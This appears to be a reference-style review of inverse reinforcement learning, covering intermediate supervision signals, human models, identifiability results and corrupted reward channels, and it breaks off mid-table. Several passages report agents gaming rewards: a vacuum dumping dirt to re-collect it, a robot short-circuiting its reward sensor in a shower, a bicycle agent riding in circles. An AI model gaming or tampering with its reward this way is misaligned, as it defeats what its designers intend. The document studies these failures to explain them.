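# Supervision signals between demonstrations and reward in inverse reinforcement learning

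## Demonstrations, rewards and the signals between them

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that tries to work out what a person wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or action, and a program called an agent learns by trial and error to accumulate as much reward as it can. In IRL, the learner instead starts with a record of someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour makes sense.

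People turned to learning from demonstrations because rewards are hard to write. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) attributes this partly to users understanding their objectives only implicitly. A driver knows good driving when she sees it, but she could not list the weights she puts on speed, comfort and distance from cyclists. Recording her driving is far easier. *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the subject in The Gradient that also uses driving as an example, quotes the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell on why to infer a reward instead of just copying behavior: the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". A good reward function would still apply on a road the driver never drove, where a copy of her steering would be little help.

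A recorded demonstration is easy to get but hard to interpret. Knowing the intended reward, the function that expresses what the person wants, would remove the ambiguity, but nobody can observe it. People can provide plenty of other data, such as naming a halfway point, picking the better of two attempts, briefly taking the wheel or marking one step as wrong. Each of these reveals more about the reward than a raw demonstration does, without being the reward itself. The literature has no agreed name for them, so we call them "intermediate signals".

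### How IRL works

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set S of states, a set A of actions, a transition function T(s′|s,a) that gives the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function R. For a car, the states are its possible positions and orientations, the actions are the signals to the steering and brakes, and T describes the car's physics. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward on average. IRL starts with an MDP without its reward function, written MDP∖R in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017). The learner also gets a demonstration, a sequence (s₀,a₀), (s₁,a₁), …, (sₙ,aₙ) of states and the actions the person took in them.

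In the Bayesian version the learner begins with a prior P(R), its degree of belief in each candidate reward before it has seen anything, and updates:

P(R | s₀…sₙ, a₀…aₙ) ∝ P(R) × P(a₀ | s₀, R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, R)

Each factor after the prior is the probability that someone with reward R would have done what this person did at that step. To compute it the learner needs a human model, an assumed rule by which a person's reward produces the person's behaviour. The common choice is Boltzmann rationality (also called softmax noise), under which people choose better options more often but not always:

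P(a | s, R) = exp(β·Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s,a′))

Here Q(s,a) is the reward that follows from choosing a, including later rewards, and the sum runs over all available actions a′. The constant β sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always choosing the best action.

Suppose the learner considers only two possibilities, equally likely at first: a colleague gets reward 1 from coffee and 0 from tea, or the other way round. She picks coffee. With β = 1, the odds that she prefers coffee are e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, and after three coffees in a row they are about 20 to 1. With β = 5, a single coffee gives odds of about 148 to 1. How strongly her choice counts as evidence, and for which preference, depends on the human model. A learner that knew the tea had run out should infer nothing from her choosing coffee.

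Real problems have many more candidate rewards, and finding the optimal policy for even one of them can take a lot of computation, so most IRL methods approximate this calculation. A more serious problem than the approximation is misspecification, where the true process lies outside the set of models the learner considers.

### Alice and the tedious task

Steinhardt and Evans illustrate misspecification with a hypothetical person, Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she either works, for an immediate reward of −1, or waits, for an immediate reward of 0. If she works, she later receives a reward R for completing the task, minus a tiny penalty that grows with each day of delay. She receives no reward for completing it after the deadline. The learner knows the immediate reward for working and the delay penalty, and has to infer R, which represents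 how much Alice cares about finishing the task.

A perfectly rational Alice would do the task on day 1 or never. If finishing is worth more than the effort, delay only adds to the penalty, and if it is worth less, she has no reason to start on any day. But this Alice waits eight days and does the task on the ninth.

Steinhardt and Evans ran Bayesian inference on Alice's choices with two models of human behavior. One treats Alice as optimal apart from Boltzmann noise of unknown size, a typical assumption in IRL. After six days of waiting, a learner using this model assigns very high probability to R being too small to justify the work, which would mean that Alice does not care about her paper. When she then finishes it, the estimate of R returns to roughly its value before day 1, so the learner has gained little from nine days of data. An optimal agent with little noise would never wait that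 long and then work, so the best explanation left in the model is that Alice acts more or less at random, and random actions carry no information about R.

The other model also allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which people give less weight to effort or reward that is t days away, by a factor such as 1/(1+kt). The factor falls steeply over the first few days and slowly afterwards, so work seems much less unpleasant if it can wait until tomorrow. This can produce procrastination. Suppose k is 1, the work is worth −1 to Alice, finishing is worth 5, and the reward arrives three days after the work, and ignore the tiny penalty. Working today is then worth −1 + 5/4 = 0.25 to her, while the prospect of working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 5/5 = 0.5, so she waits. She makes the same choice every day until day nine, when she can't delay any longer and works because 0.25 is better than nothing. She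 values finishing five times as much as she dislikes the work, but the optimal model would infer from her behaviour that she is indifferent to the task.

With discounting among its hypotheses, the learner never becomes confident that Alice does not care. This improvement is modest, because it comes from a simulation of one invented person and the designers already knew which bias to include. More days of the same data would not fix the simpler model. Steinhardt and Evans note that a longer deadline would widen the gap between the two models.

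Suppose somebody asks Alice on day 3 whether a finished paper is worth a day of tedium to her. A truthful yes means that R is greater than the cost of the work, which is what the learner got wrong after watching her for six days. Her answer could also be wrong. She may want to sound diligent, and Davey (2018), in *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, an interview with Evans, warns that human feedback is often biased too. But the errors in her answers may differ from those in her behaviour, so a learner with both kinds of data is less vulnerable to the errors in either.

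### Why more behaviour may not help

Besides procrastination, Steinhardt and Evans consider cases where the human model is wrong about what the person could do, what she knew or what she was planning. For example, if someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes he knew it was closed infers that he likes walking. *Data for IRL*, a research summary written for a Swiss summer programme on existential risk, describes a case where the problem is missing data. An agent fetches a key from one corner of a room and uses it to open a chest in another. If the data doesn't record whether the agent is holding the key, maximum entropy IRL, a standard algorithm, places some reward along the route and misses the connection between key and chest.

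Long plans cause a subtler problem by making predictive accuracy a poor guide to whether a learner has found the right reward. Suppose a person spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A model on which she simply enjoys boring tasks predicts her actions correctly 99% of the time. A model that has her goal right but contains small errors elsewhere can easily do worse. Steinhardt and Evans think it reasonable to reply that the model with the right goal would also predict finer details, such as how she goes about the work. They are still uneasy because of a precedent in language modelling. Linguists hold that sentences have a tree structure, but models that ignored this structure had predicted the next word better than models that used it.

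Steinhardt and Evans's hardest case is Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a universally effective treatment became available. Perhaps he is in denial about the health effects, or thinks he would relapse anyway. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour across a wide range of hypothetical situations, but it may still be false, because addiction would explain the same behaviour. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that standard IRL would miss a person's true values even with unlimited data from random hypothetical situations. It needs the right kind of data, or assumptions about people strong enough to replace it, because behaviour alone cannot determine both a person's reward and their biases.

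They do mention a partial solution. People's decisions tend to fit their values better when they have put more effort into them, for example by thinking for a long time, consulting experts or trying the options first. On that view, some choices deserve more weight than others, and it can be worth asking people for a considered choice they would not otherwise have made.

### From raw records to reward labels

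The signals differ in how directly they bear on the reward. Teaching someone to make risotto gives an example of each.

| Signal | What it is | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Raw record | Behaviour that somebody logged for another purpose | A week of footage from a camera on the ceiling |
| Curated demonstration | A recorded run of the task, with states and actions separated | The cook makes the dish once while a helper notes every ingredient and hob setting |
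| Subgoal | A state to reach on the way | "Get the onions soft before the rice goes in" |
| Correction | A change to what the learner is doing | The cook reaches across and turns the heat down |
| Comparison | A choice between attempts | She tastes two plates and points to the left one |
| Step judgement | A verdict on one step of an attempt | "The onions were fine, the stock went in too fast" |
| Proxy reward | A rule, written or learned, that stands in for the intended reward | Ten points for serving within 25 minutes |
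| Reward label | The number that the intended reward gives to a state or action | This plate is a 7, everything considered |

A ranking is a comparison among more than two attempts. A debiased judgement is any of these human answers after someone has changed the question, or how the answer is interpreted, to avoid mistaking a systematic error for a preference.

The top two rows differ more than they appear to. Much of the hope for IRL rests on raw records, since any record of human behavior is potential data, and Steinhardt and Evans count trillions of data points in Facebook's logs alone. But film and history books are not divided into states and actions. In a video of two pilots in a cockpit, the frames may jump forward in time, and a nod between the pilots may be an action that matters. If one of them hits back at an attacker by reflex, somebody has to decide whether the blow reflects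 his values at all. An off-the-shelf action classifier would build in an answer without anyone noticing. Website logs are easier to divide, because the page on the screen is the state and the click is the action. But they leave out people who can barely use a computer, as well as most of what everyone else does. For example, they may record a student reading Wikipedia but probably not the exam she was studying for. Steinhardt and Evans therefore claim that IRL needs curated data, which already requires human work.

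At the other end, the reward label in the table is an ideal. A real cook who says "7" is reporting on her intended reward, possibly with some error.

The rows are not ranked by merit, as the proxy reward shows. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, a Future of Life Institute document, repeats an example from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's work. A robot vacuum cleaner has the task of cleaning up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own container, so it repeatedly dumps the dirt on the floor and cleans it up again. The amount of dirt collected has the exact form of a reward function, since it gives a number for every action, but it is further from what the owner wants than the owner pointing to whichever of two floors is cleaner would be.

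### Collected and constructed signals

Some signals require extra work from a person. *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Ohn-Bar and colleagues, 2018) describes a method in which subgoals split a path-planning task into smaller ones. The learner requests a partial demonstration of a smaller task when it performs poorly on it, so the person supplies new information where the learner lacks it.

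An algorithm can also construct a signal from existing data. *Learning from Demonstration for Shaping* discusses shaping rewards, extra rewards that guide an agent while it learns. In Cart-Pole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart, a designer can write a shaping reward by hand that subtracts points as the pole tilts away from the centre. This takes detailed knowledge of the task and becomes infeasible as the number of state variables grows. Alternatively, an algorithm can measure how similar the agent's current state is to the states in an expert's demonstration and reward the agent for similarity.

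Constructed signals are attractive because they require nothing more from the person than the original demonstration. However, they contain no information about the person's wishes that was not already in the demonstration or the designer's assumptions. For example, a similarity bonus built from Alice's first six days rewards the agent for waiting. With a good demonstration, the same construction can save a great deal of trial and error, so its value depends heavily on the demonstration and assumptions used to build it.

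### Effort, ease of learning and fidelity

Comparing signals fairly takes three measures, and it is easy to mistake a gain on one of them for a gain on all.

Effort is the time, skill and attention a person needs to provide the signal. Demonstrations take little extra effort when the person was going to do the task anyway, as with driving to work. They take more in robotics, where Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) report in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* that high-quality demonstrations are difficult to get.

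Ease of learning is how much data and computation the learner needs to get a usable reward function. Comparisons do badly here because, as Palan and colleagues point out, the learner must recover a continuous function of many variables from answers that have only two possible values. Each answer carries at most one bit, so ten answers can distinguish at most 1,024 candidate rewards, and only if every question splits the remaining candidates exactly in half. Subgoals look better. Pan and colleagues report that, on several discrete path-planning tasks, their method needed only a fraction of the demonstration data that a baseline IRL model used. This may not have saved the person any effort, though, because somebody has to come up with the subgoals.

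Fidelity is how well behaviour optimised for the signal scores on the intended reward. Write R* for the intended reward, R̂ for the reward function that the learner takes from the signal, and π for a policy that is optimal for R̂. Then:

fidelity = the expected total of R* when the agent follows π

The agent optimizes R̂ but is scored by R*. For the vacuum cleaner, R̂ is dirt collected and R* is something like the cleanliness of the floor, and a policy that scores very well on R̂ does terribly on R*. The definition also separates fidelity from fit to the data. According to Zhou and Li, in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a reward function inferred to match the demonstrations often fails to capture the objective of the task. They therefore treat demonstrations as weak evidence and use them to derive a set of candidate rewards that suit the task and do not merely fit the data.

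Fidelity is the most important measure and the hardest to take, because R* can't be observed directly in real people. In a simulation, the experimenter specifies R*, hides it from the learner and computes the score at the end. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Owain Evans* describes a research project by Evans that planned to compare what its algorithms inferred with people's own judgements about their preferences. This is probably the most natural check available for real people, but it tests inferences from one kind of human behaviour against another, self-report, which can also be wrong.

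### Early statements of the idea

It is unclear who first proposed learning from something easier than the full reward. A clear early statement is in the Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), a catalogue of research topics that Richard Mallah wrote for discussion at the Beneficial AI 2017 meeting. Its section on imitating humans points to a trade-off between the depth of the objectives one would like to uncover and how easily a system can learn shorter-term or instrumental goals. Mallah cites an earlier source for this trade-off, so the idea predates the catalogue. The institute's other survey, which contains the vacuum cleaner example, recommends IRL as a possible way to learn values but does not mention signals between demonstrations and reward.

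The catalogue's pages on oversight form a second strand, which largely follows *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. These pages start from a reward that exists but takes a lot of effort to evaluate. The agent might see it on only a small subset of steps, or people might give "noisy hints about the correct evaluations", which the catalogue calls distant supervision. Carroll (2018), in *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches*, compared whole families of methods by the training signal they use and by what they assume about the human. Even so, *Data for IRL* later complained that hardly anyone apart from Steinhardt and Evans had thought about what data IRL needs.

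Mallah considered instrumental goals a valid next step for research, on the condition that what people want for its own sake is distinguished from what they want as a means, which researchers still have to do. Without that distinction, a kitchen robot that has learned "get the onions soft" will keep softening onions even for a guest who cannot eat them.

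## What theory says each signal reveals about the reward

When a cook turns down the heat under a dish that a kitchen robot is making, she reveals something about what she wants, though she neither gives a reward nor demonstrates the dish. To learn from her correction, the robot needs a model of how people make corrections, just as it needs a model of how they give demonstrations. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposes a single model for most of the signals people give. It treats whatever a person does as a choice from a set of options, and assumes that she tends to pick the option that leads to the best robot behaviour.

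### Every signal as a choice

Sometimes the options are explicit, as when a robot shows someone two trajectories (sequences of states and actions) and asks which is better. More often they are implicit. For example, the model treats a driver's demonstration as a choice among all the routes she could drive, even though nobody gives her a list of them.

A reward function gives numbers to behaviour, so it has no number for a push on a robot's arm or for the words "avoid the rug". Jeon and colleagues therefore add a grounding function ψ, which maps each option to a trajectory, or to several trajectories with a probability for each. If O is the set of options and c is the one the person picks, then

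P(c | R, O) = exp(β·R(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β·R(ψ(c′)))

Here R(ψ(c)) is the total reward of the behaviour that c maps to, averaged if c maps to several possible behaviours, and the sum runs over all options c′ in O. This is the Boltzmann rule from the coffee example, applied to whole trajectories instead of single actions. The learner updates its beliefs as before.

| Signal | Options | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
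| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | The trajectory itself |
| Comparison | The two trajectories on offer | The trajectory itself |
| Correction | Every push she could have given the robot at that moment | The robot's planned trajectory, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
| Proxy reward | Every reward function the designer could have written | The behaviour that this function produces in the training environment |

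When someone corrects a robot by pushing its arm ten centimetres away from a vase, she presumably doesn't want the arm to swing straight back. To ground the correction, the learner therefore looks for the trajectory closest to the original that has the same start and end but goes through the new point, using a measure of closeness that spreads the push over neighbouring moments. It then compares this trajectory with the ones that other pushes would have produced.

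For proxy rewards, the grounding limits how far the learner should trust the designer's reward function, because she picked it for how it worked where she tried it. If she wrote "ten points for serving within 25 minutes" while testing on salads, the learner has little evidence about what she wants done with chicken.

The same approach works even for signals that seem crude. A person who switches a robot off could have left it alone, so Jeon and colleagues treat switching it off as a comparison between the robot staying where it is and finishing what it was doing. They also sketch a signal that resembles a step judgement, in which a person picks the best segment of a trajectory from all segments of the same length.

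### Three routes past a laptop

Suppose a robot has to carry coffee across an office. Route A is the fastest but passes over a laptop. Route B is slower and stays well clear of the laptop, and route C is the slowest and passes fairly close to it. The learner starts with two equally likely hypotheses about the person it works for, and β = 1.

| Route | Reward if she cares only about speed | Reward if she wants to avoid the laptop |
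|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

She demonstrates route B. Someone who cares only about speed would choose it with probability e¹/(e² + e¹ + e⁰), or about 0.24, and someone who wants to avoid the laptop would choose it with probability e²/(e⁰ + e² + e¹), or about 0.67. The probability that she wants to avoid the laptop therefore rises from 0.50 to about 0.73.

Now suppose that instead of demonstrating, she says she prefers C to A. A person who cares only about speed would give this answer with probability 0.12, and a person who wants to avoid the laptop would give it with probability 0.73. The probability of the second hypothesis rises to about 0.86, so the learner gains more from this one answer than from a full demonstration. If the robot had asked about B and C instead and she had preferred B, the learner would have gained nothing. B beats C by one point on both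 hypotheses, so that answer is equally likely under each and the probability stays at 0.50.

Averaged over the answers she could give, asking about A and C yields about 0.30 bits of information on which hypothesis is right, a demonstration yields about 0.28, and asking about B and C yields none. So a comparison can be more or less informative than a demonstration, depending on which two options the person sees. Demonstrations have the advantage that nobody needs to know in advance which question to ask. In an illustration by Jeon and colleagues, where a robot walks around a rug, a demonstration rules out more candidate rewards than a comparison does, because both paths in the comparison reach the goal, so choosing between them reveals nothing about whether the goal matters.

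The learner can also combine signals by multiplying their probabilities, if the signals are independent given the reward. After a demonstration of B and a preference for C over A, the laptop hypothesis has a probability of about 0.94. A robot can use the same formula to choose which kind of feedback to request next. Simulations by Jeon and colleagues favoured demonstrations early and comparisons later.

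When the options are implicit, the learner may be wrong about what they were. Suppose the person demonstrated B because she thought route A was closed. She was choosing only between B and C, so her demonstration gives no evidence about the laptop, but a learner that assumes she considered all three routes still moves to 0.73. A comparison avoids this risk because the robot supplies the options.

### Behaviour alone cannot separate wants from mistakes

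The learner in the office knew that the person picks better routes more often than worse ones. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a learner could infer without knowing how rational the person is. Their learner knows the environment and the person's complete policy π, which is what she would do in every state, so it could not learn more by watching her for longer.

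The learner must split the person's policy π into a reward R and a planner p, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that every reward function belongs to some compatible pair. The proof uses a planner that returns π for every reward. If the learner allows planners like that, the person's behavior rules out no reward function.

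Nobody would take such a planner seriously, and the usual way to exclude silly hypotheses is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They then describe three pairs that fit any policy perfectly:

- a planner that always returns π, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a greedy planner that maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing whatever π does and 0 for anything else;
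- a planner that minimises immediate reward, with the negative of that reward.

In the first pair the person wants nothing, and in the second she does exactly what she wants. A preference for simplicity favours all three pairs, because they are about as simple as a compatible pair can be. A program can produce π from any compatible pair by applying the planner to the reward, so no pair can be much simpler than π. Each of these three can be built from π with a few extra lines of code.

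The pair that most people would consider correct is probably much more complex. It has to specify how strong each bias is, for example why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to specify what counts as rational, which people judge differently across cultures and even depending on the order of the questions. Armstrong and Mindermann argue at length for this conjecture but do not prove it.

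Another part of their result does not depend on the conjecture. If (p, R) fits the policy, so does (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite. The Boltzmann formula, for example, contains only the product of β and R, so changing the sign of both leaves it unchanged. A person who wants to protect the laptop and usually chooses well behaves exactly like a person who wants to destroy it and usually chooses badly. The two descriptions differ by only a couple of minus signs, so preferring the simpler one hardly helps a robot choose between them. If it inferred the wrong one, it would do the reverse of what the person wants.

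The result has limits because Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the correct pair is the shortest, but that would amount to building in the answer. Adding the program's running time to the measure does not help identify the correct pair. Inference may still be possible with further assumptions. People often agree about each other's wants and mistakes, so they must share assumptions beyond simplicity that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and a learner would need some of them too.

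### Assumptions about mistakes, and speech

The most direct approach Rohin Shah discusses in *Future directions for ambitious value learning* is to assume something about the mistakes people make. A designer can specify a particular bias, as Steinhardt and Evans did when they let the learner consider hyperbolic discounting. Alternatively, the learner can estimate the biases and the reward together, initially assuming that people are roughly rational. Shah accepts that any specific model of human mistakes will be wrong, but hopes that one that is not too wrong will be good enough.

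Another possible signal is how the person reaches her decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player with a strong hand who stays in the game while her opponent bets confidently. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites but lead to the same action. The steps of her reasoning would show which reward is right, if somebody could read them and knew what each step referred to. This is hard with a computer program and much harder with a brain.

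Shah also suggests using speech as evidence alongside actions, for example by asking the poker player what she wants. Strictly, this doesn't escape the theorem, because speech is itself behaviour and someone might want the opposite of whatever she says she wants. Speech helps only with a further assumption, such as that inferences from speech and from actions should mostly agree, and a rule for when they conflict. When he wrote, Shah knew of no work that tried to resolve such conflicts.

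The same applies to every signal in this reference. Comparisons, corrections and subgoals are all things that people do, and as Joar Skalse points out in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, every method has to assume some link between the reward and the data. An intermediate signal can make that link more believable. For example, an ordinary person may put off writing a paper that she cares about, but she is unlikely to answer "C" when she prefers A and nobody is pressuring her.

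### What remains open with the right human model

Even if the human model is correct and the data unlimited, several rewards may fit the data equally well. This is called partial identifiability. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how far this ambiguity extends for different kinds of data. For each kind, they list the changes one could make to a reward without changing the data.

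The first is potential shaping, which adds γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Φ can be any function that gives a number to each state, and the discount factor γ is how much a reward counts if it arrives one step later. Suppose γ is 0.9 and Φ is 10 at a bakery and 0 everywhere else. A courier gets an extra 9 for arriving at the bakery and loses 10 for leaving it. If she leaves on the next step, the loss is discounted to 9 and cancels the gain. If she stays for good, she loses 1 on every step, which also adds up to 9 after discounting. The new reward function seems to favor the bakery, but every route from her depot is worth the same as before.

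The second change, which Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible outcomes of one action. Suppose a bus arrives on time half the time and late the other half. A commuter gets a reward of 4 for arriving on time and 0 for being late, so taking the bus is worth 2 to her on average. It would also be worth 2 if she got 0 for being on time and 4 for being late. Her decision to take the bus depends only on the average, so a learner couldn't tell from any number of her commutes whether she prefers to be on time.

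| Unlimited data of this kind | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same |
|---|---|
| What an optimal person does in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| How often a Boltzmann-rational person takes each action in every state | Potential shaping; S′-redistribution |
| The exact total reward of every complete run | Potential shaping with Φ = 0 at every starting state; changes in places that no run can reach |
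| How often a person with Boltzmann noise prefers one complete run to another | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state; changes in places that no run can reach |
| How often she prefers one fragment of a run to another | Changes to impossible transitions only |
| A perfectly consistent ordering of fragments | Multiplying every reward by a positive number; changes to impossible transitions; in some environments, other changes that keep the order |

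Comparisons do very well by this measure. If the commuter says only whether she prefers the ride that arrived on time or the one that arrived late, she gives the learner information that no number of demonstrations could provide. Comparing fragments of runs reveals even more than the exact total reward of every run, because a total doesn't show which steps contributed to it. But she would have to compare fragments of any length, including a single step with nothing at all, and it isn't obvious that people could answer such questions meaningfully.

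A person who makes mistakes can reveal more about the reward than one who never does. Suppose routes A, B and C are worth 3, 1 and 0 in one case and 1.5, 1 and 0 in another. A judge who never errs ranks them A, B, C in both cases. A judge with Boltzmann noise and β = 1 prefers A to B 88% of the time in the first case and 62% in the second, so her error rate shows how much more A is worth than B. Skalse and colleagues warn that this inference relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on asking about each pair many times. A real person who sees the same question again would probably repeat her answer.

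### When the ambiguity is harmless

Ambiguity about the reward does no harm if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended use. For example, the courier's employer may not care which of two reward functions is correct, so long as a robot that optimises either one takes the same route. Skalse and colleagues find that the ambiguity is harmless for most kinds of data when the robot computes an optimal policy and uses it in the environment where it learned.

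Perfectly consistent comparisons are the exception because they reveal only a ranking. Suppose a lift takes the robot down route A or route C with equal probability. In the first case above, the lift is worth 1.5 on average, which is better than route B. In the second, it is worth 0.75, which is worse than route B. The ranking A, B, C is the same in both cases, so the robot cannot use it to decide whether to take the lift. Whenever outcomes depend on chance, the robot needs to know how much better one outcome is than another.

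A change of environment causes more trouble. Suppose the learner has concluded that the commuter gets a reward of 4 for being late and 0 for being on time, and the bus company then improves its service so that nine buses in ten are on time. Taking the bus is now worth 3.6 to her, but the learner values it at 0.4. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new environment changes the outcome of an action, the average reward that the learner expects from that action can be any number, even though the learned reward fits the old data perfectly. This result assumes that rewards can depend on where an action leads, which many IRL methods don't allow, but it weakens the hope that a learned reward will still apply in a new environment.

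Combining two kinds of data should help when each resolves ambiguity that the other leaves. But Skalse and colleagues observe that, within one environment, most data sources leave similar ambiguities, and they expect data from several environments to help more. Their results also describe only what unlimited data could reveal, not how many comparisons a learner needs, which often matters most when people have to provide them.

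### Identifiability results from 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly made the ambiguity of demonstrations more exact. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains it through the formula for a softmax policy. The probabilities of actions depend only on the differences between their values, so adding the same amount to every action's value in a state changes nothing that an observer could see. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates a formula for every reward that fits a given policy π of this type, which in simplified form is

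r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + ν(s) − γ·E[ν(s′)]

where E[ν(s′)] is the average of ν over the states that may come next. Any function ν of the state gives a reward that fits perfectly. To end up with one reward, a researcher has to add something that is not in the data, such as a preference for sparse rewards or a convention about ν.

The simplest convention is ν = 0, which makes the reward of an action the logarithm of how often the person takes it. This closely resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's second pair, in which people want exactly what they do. The convention is a good way to get a unique answer for statistical purposes, but uniqueness is no reason to think the answer is closer to what the person wants.

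More data of the same kind won't shrink this set of possible rewards. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) emphasises that rewards which depend on the state and the action remain ambiguous "regardless of how rich the data is". Demonstrations do determine rewards that depend on the state alone, up to a constant, under a condition on how actions lead to new states. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the main result from small, finite problems to much more general sets of states and actions, where the reward can also vary freely in situations the demonstrator has zero probability of reaching.

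*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that a reward learned from several environments will transfer to a new one, even if the data doesn't fully identify the reward, provided that the environments' transition matrices (tables of where each action leads) are linearly independent. Roughly, this means that none of the environments is a mixture of the others. The proof supports the advice to vary the environment, and it suggests that a demonstrator's time may be better spent in a new environment than on more demonstrations in a familiar one.

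*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies settings with several agents, where it can be impossible to recover the exact reward from watching one fixed pair of policies. It instead looks for a reward under which an agent would respond to the others in approximately the same way as under the true reward.

Most of these results assume that the learner can see the states on which the reward depends, but often it cannot. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the examples of suffering and biodiversity, which people care about but no sensor can measure. It lists two open problems. The first is to determine when a learner could identify such a reward from comparisons or occasional scores. The second is to determine whether a learner that can't identify the reward could at least find upper and lower bounds tight enough to rule out catastrophic actions.

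### Corrupted rewards

Even reward labels, which give the learner the reward as a number, can mislead it, because the number can be corrupted before the learner receives it. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) imagine a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. They model this by adding to an MDP a corruption function that maps the true reward in each state to the reward the agent observes. In the shower, the function returns 1 whatever the true reward is.

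If rewards can be corrupted in any way, the agent cannot learn what to do. The proof relies on opposites, much like the pair (−p, −R). If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, every true reward function has an opposite, in which each reward r becomes 1 − r, and some corruption function makes the two look identical to the agent. Whatever the agent does, it gains under one reward function what it would lose under the other. Its worst-case regret, the most it can fall short of the best policy, is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent. Armstrong and Mindermann use this result to show that not knowing a person's planner leads to equally high regret.

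Everitt and colleagues show that knowing that only a few states are corrupt may not be enough for an agent to do well, even in environments where it is easy to move around and good states are plentiful. They construct cases with at most two corrupt states in which an agent that reasons carefully about corruption still does almost as badly as possible. With 100 states that might be corrupt, it can lose 0.99 out of a possible 1 per step in the long run. This happens because the agent sees a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it can't check that reward from any other state.

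Richer data can help an agent identify the true reward even when some of its observations are false. Everitt and colleagues call feedback "decoupled" when the agent can learn about the reward of one state while it is in another. A supervisor's actions provide such feedback because they show which of the states ahead she prefers. Stories about situations the agent has never been in also provide it, as does a person's careful evaluation of a recorded event. Suppose two states each have a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them corrupts what the agent observes there. An ordinary agent observes each state's reward only from that state. If it sees 0 in the first and 1 in the second, the true rewards could be 0 and 1, but they could also be 0 and 0 or 1 and 1 if one reading is false. An agent with decoupled feedback can observe both rewards from both states. If it sees 0 and 1 each time,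 those must be the true rewards, because at least one of the states is not corrupt.

More generally, if at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn the true reward of any state that it can observe either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states, since the majority must then be right. This is the clearest theoretical reason to collect more than one kind of signal, but it holds only if the errors are not all alike. A faulty sensor meets this condition fairly well, because the fault depends on where the agent is standing, and the agent can observe from somewhere else. A person's bias, however, can be the same everywhere. If she overrates speed in the kitchen, in the car and at the office, every observation will agree and the majority will be wrong. Everitt and colleagues accept that human irrationality probably calls for different assumptions from those behind their theorem.

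## When an easier signal still leads to the intended behaviour

A reward that captures exactly what someone wants is often hard to learn from. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* gives the example of a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. An agent that explores at random may try for a long time before it succeeds once, and until then every attempt earns 0. Designers therefore tend to substitute a denser reward, which gives feedback at most steps, and adjust it by trial and error until the agent learns quickly. But the agent optimises the substitute, so it may learn behaviour the designer didn't intend.

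### A bonus for getting nearer

In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm described an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen (2016) recounts this in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on a 1999 paper in which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out how to avoid the problem. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential-Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, warn that naive rewards can conflict with the desired behaviour and make a robot's performance erratic.

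A small example shows what goes wrong. An agent is two steps from a goal that gives a reward of 10. It can take up to 30 steps, loses 0.1 per step, and stops when it reaches the goal. To help it learn, the designer adds a bonus of 1 for each step toward the goal, but no extra penalty for moving away.

| What the agent does | Original reward | With +1 for each step nearer | With a potential of minus the distance |
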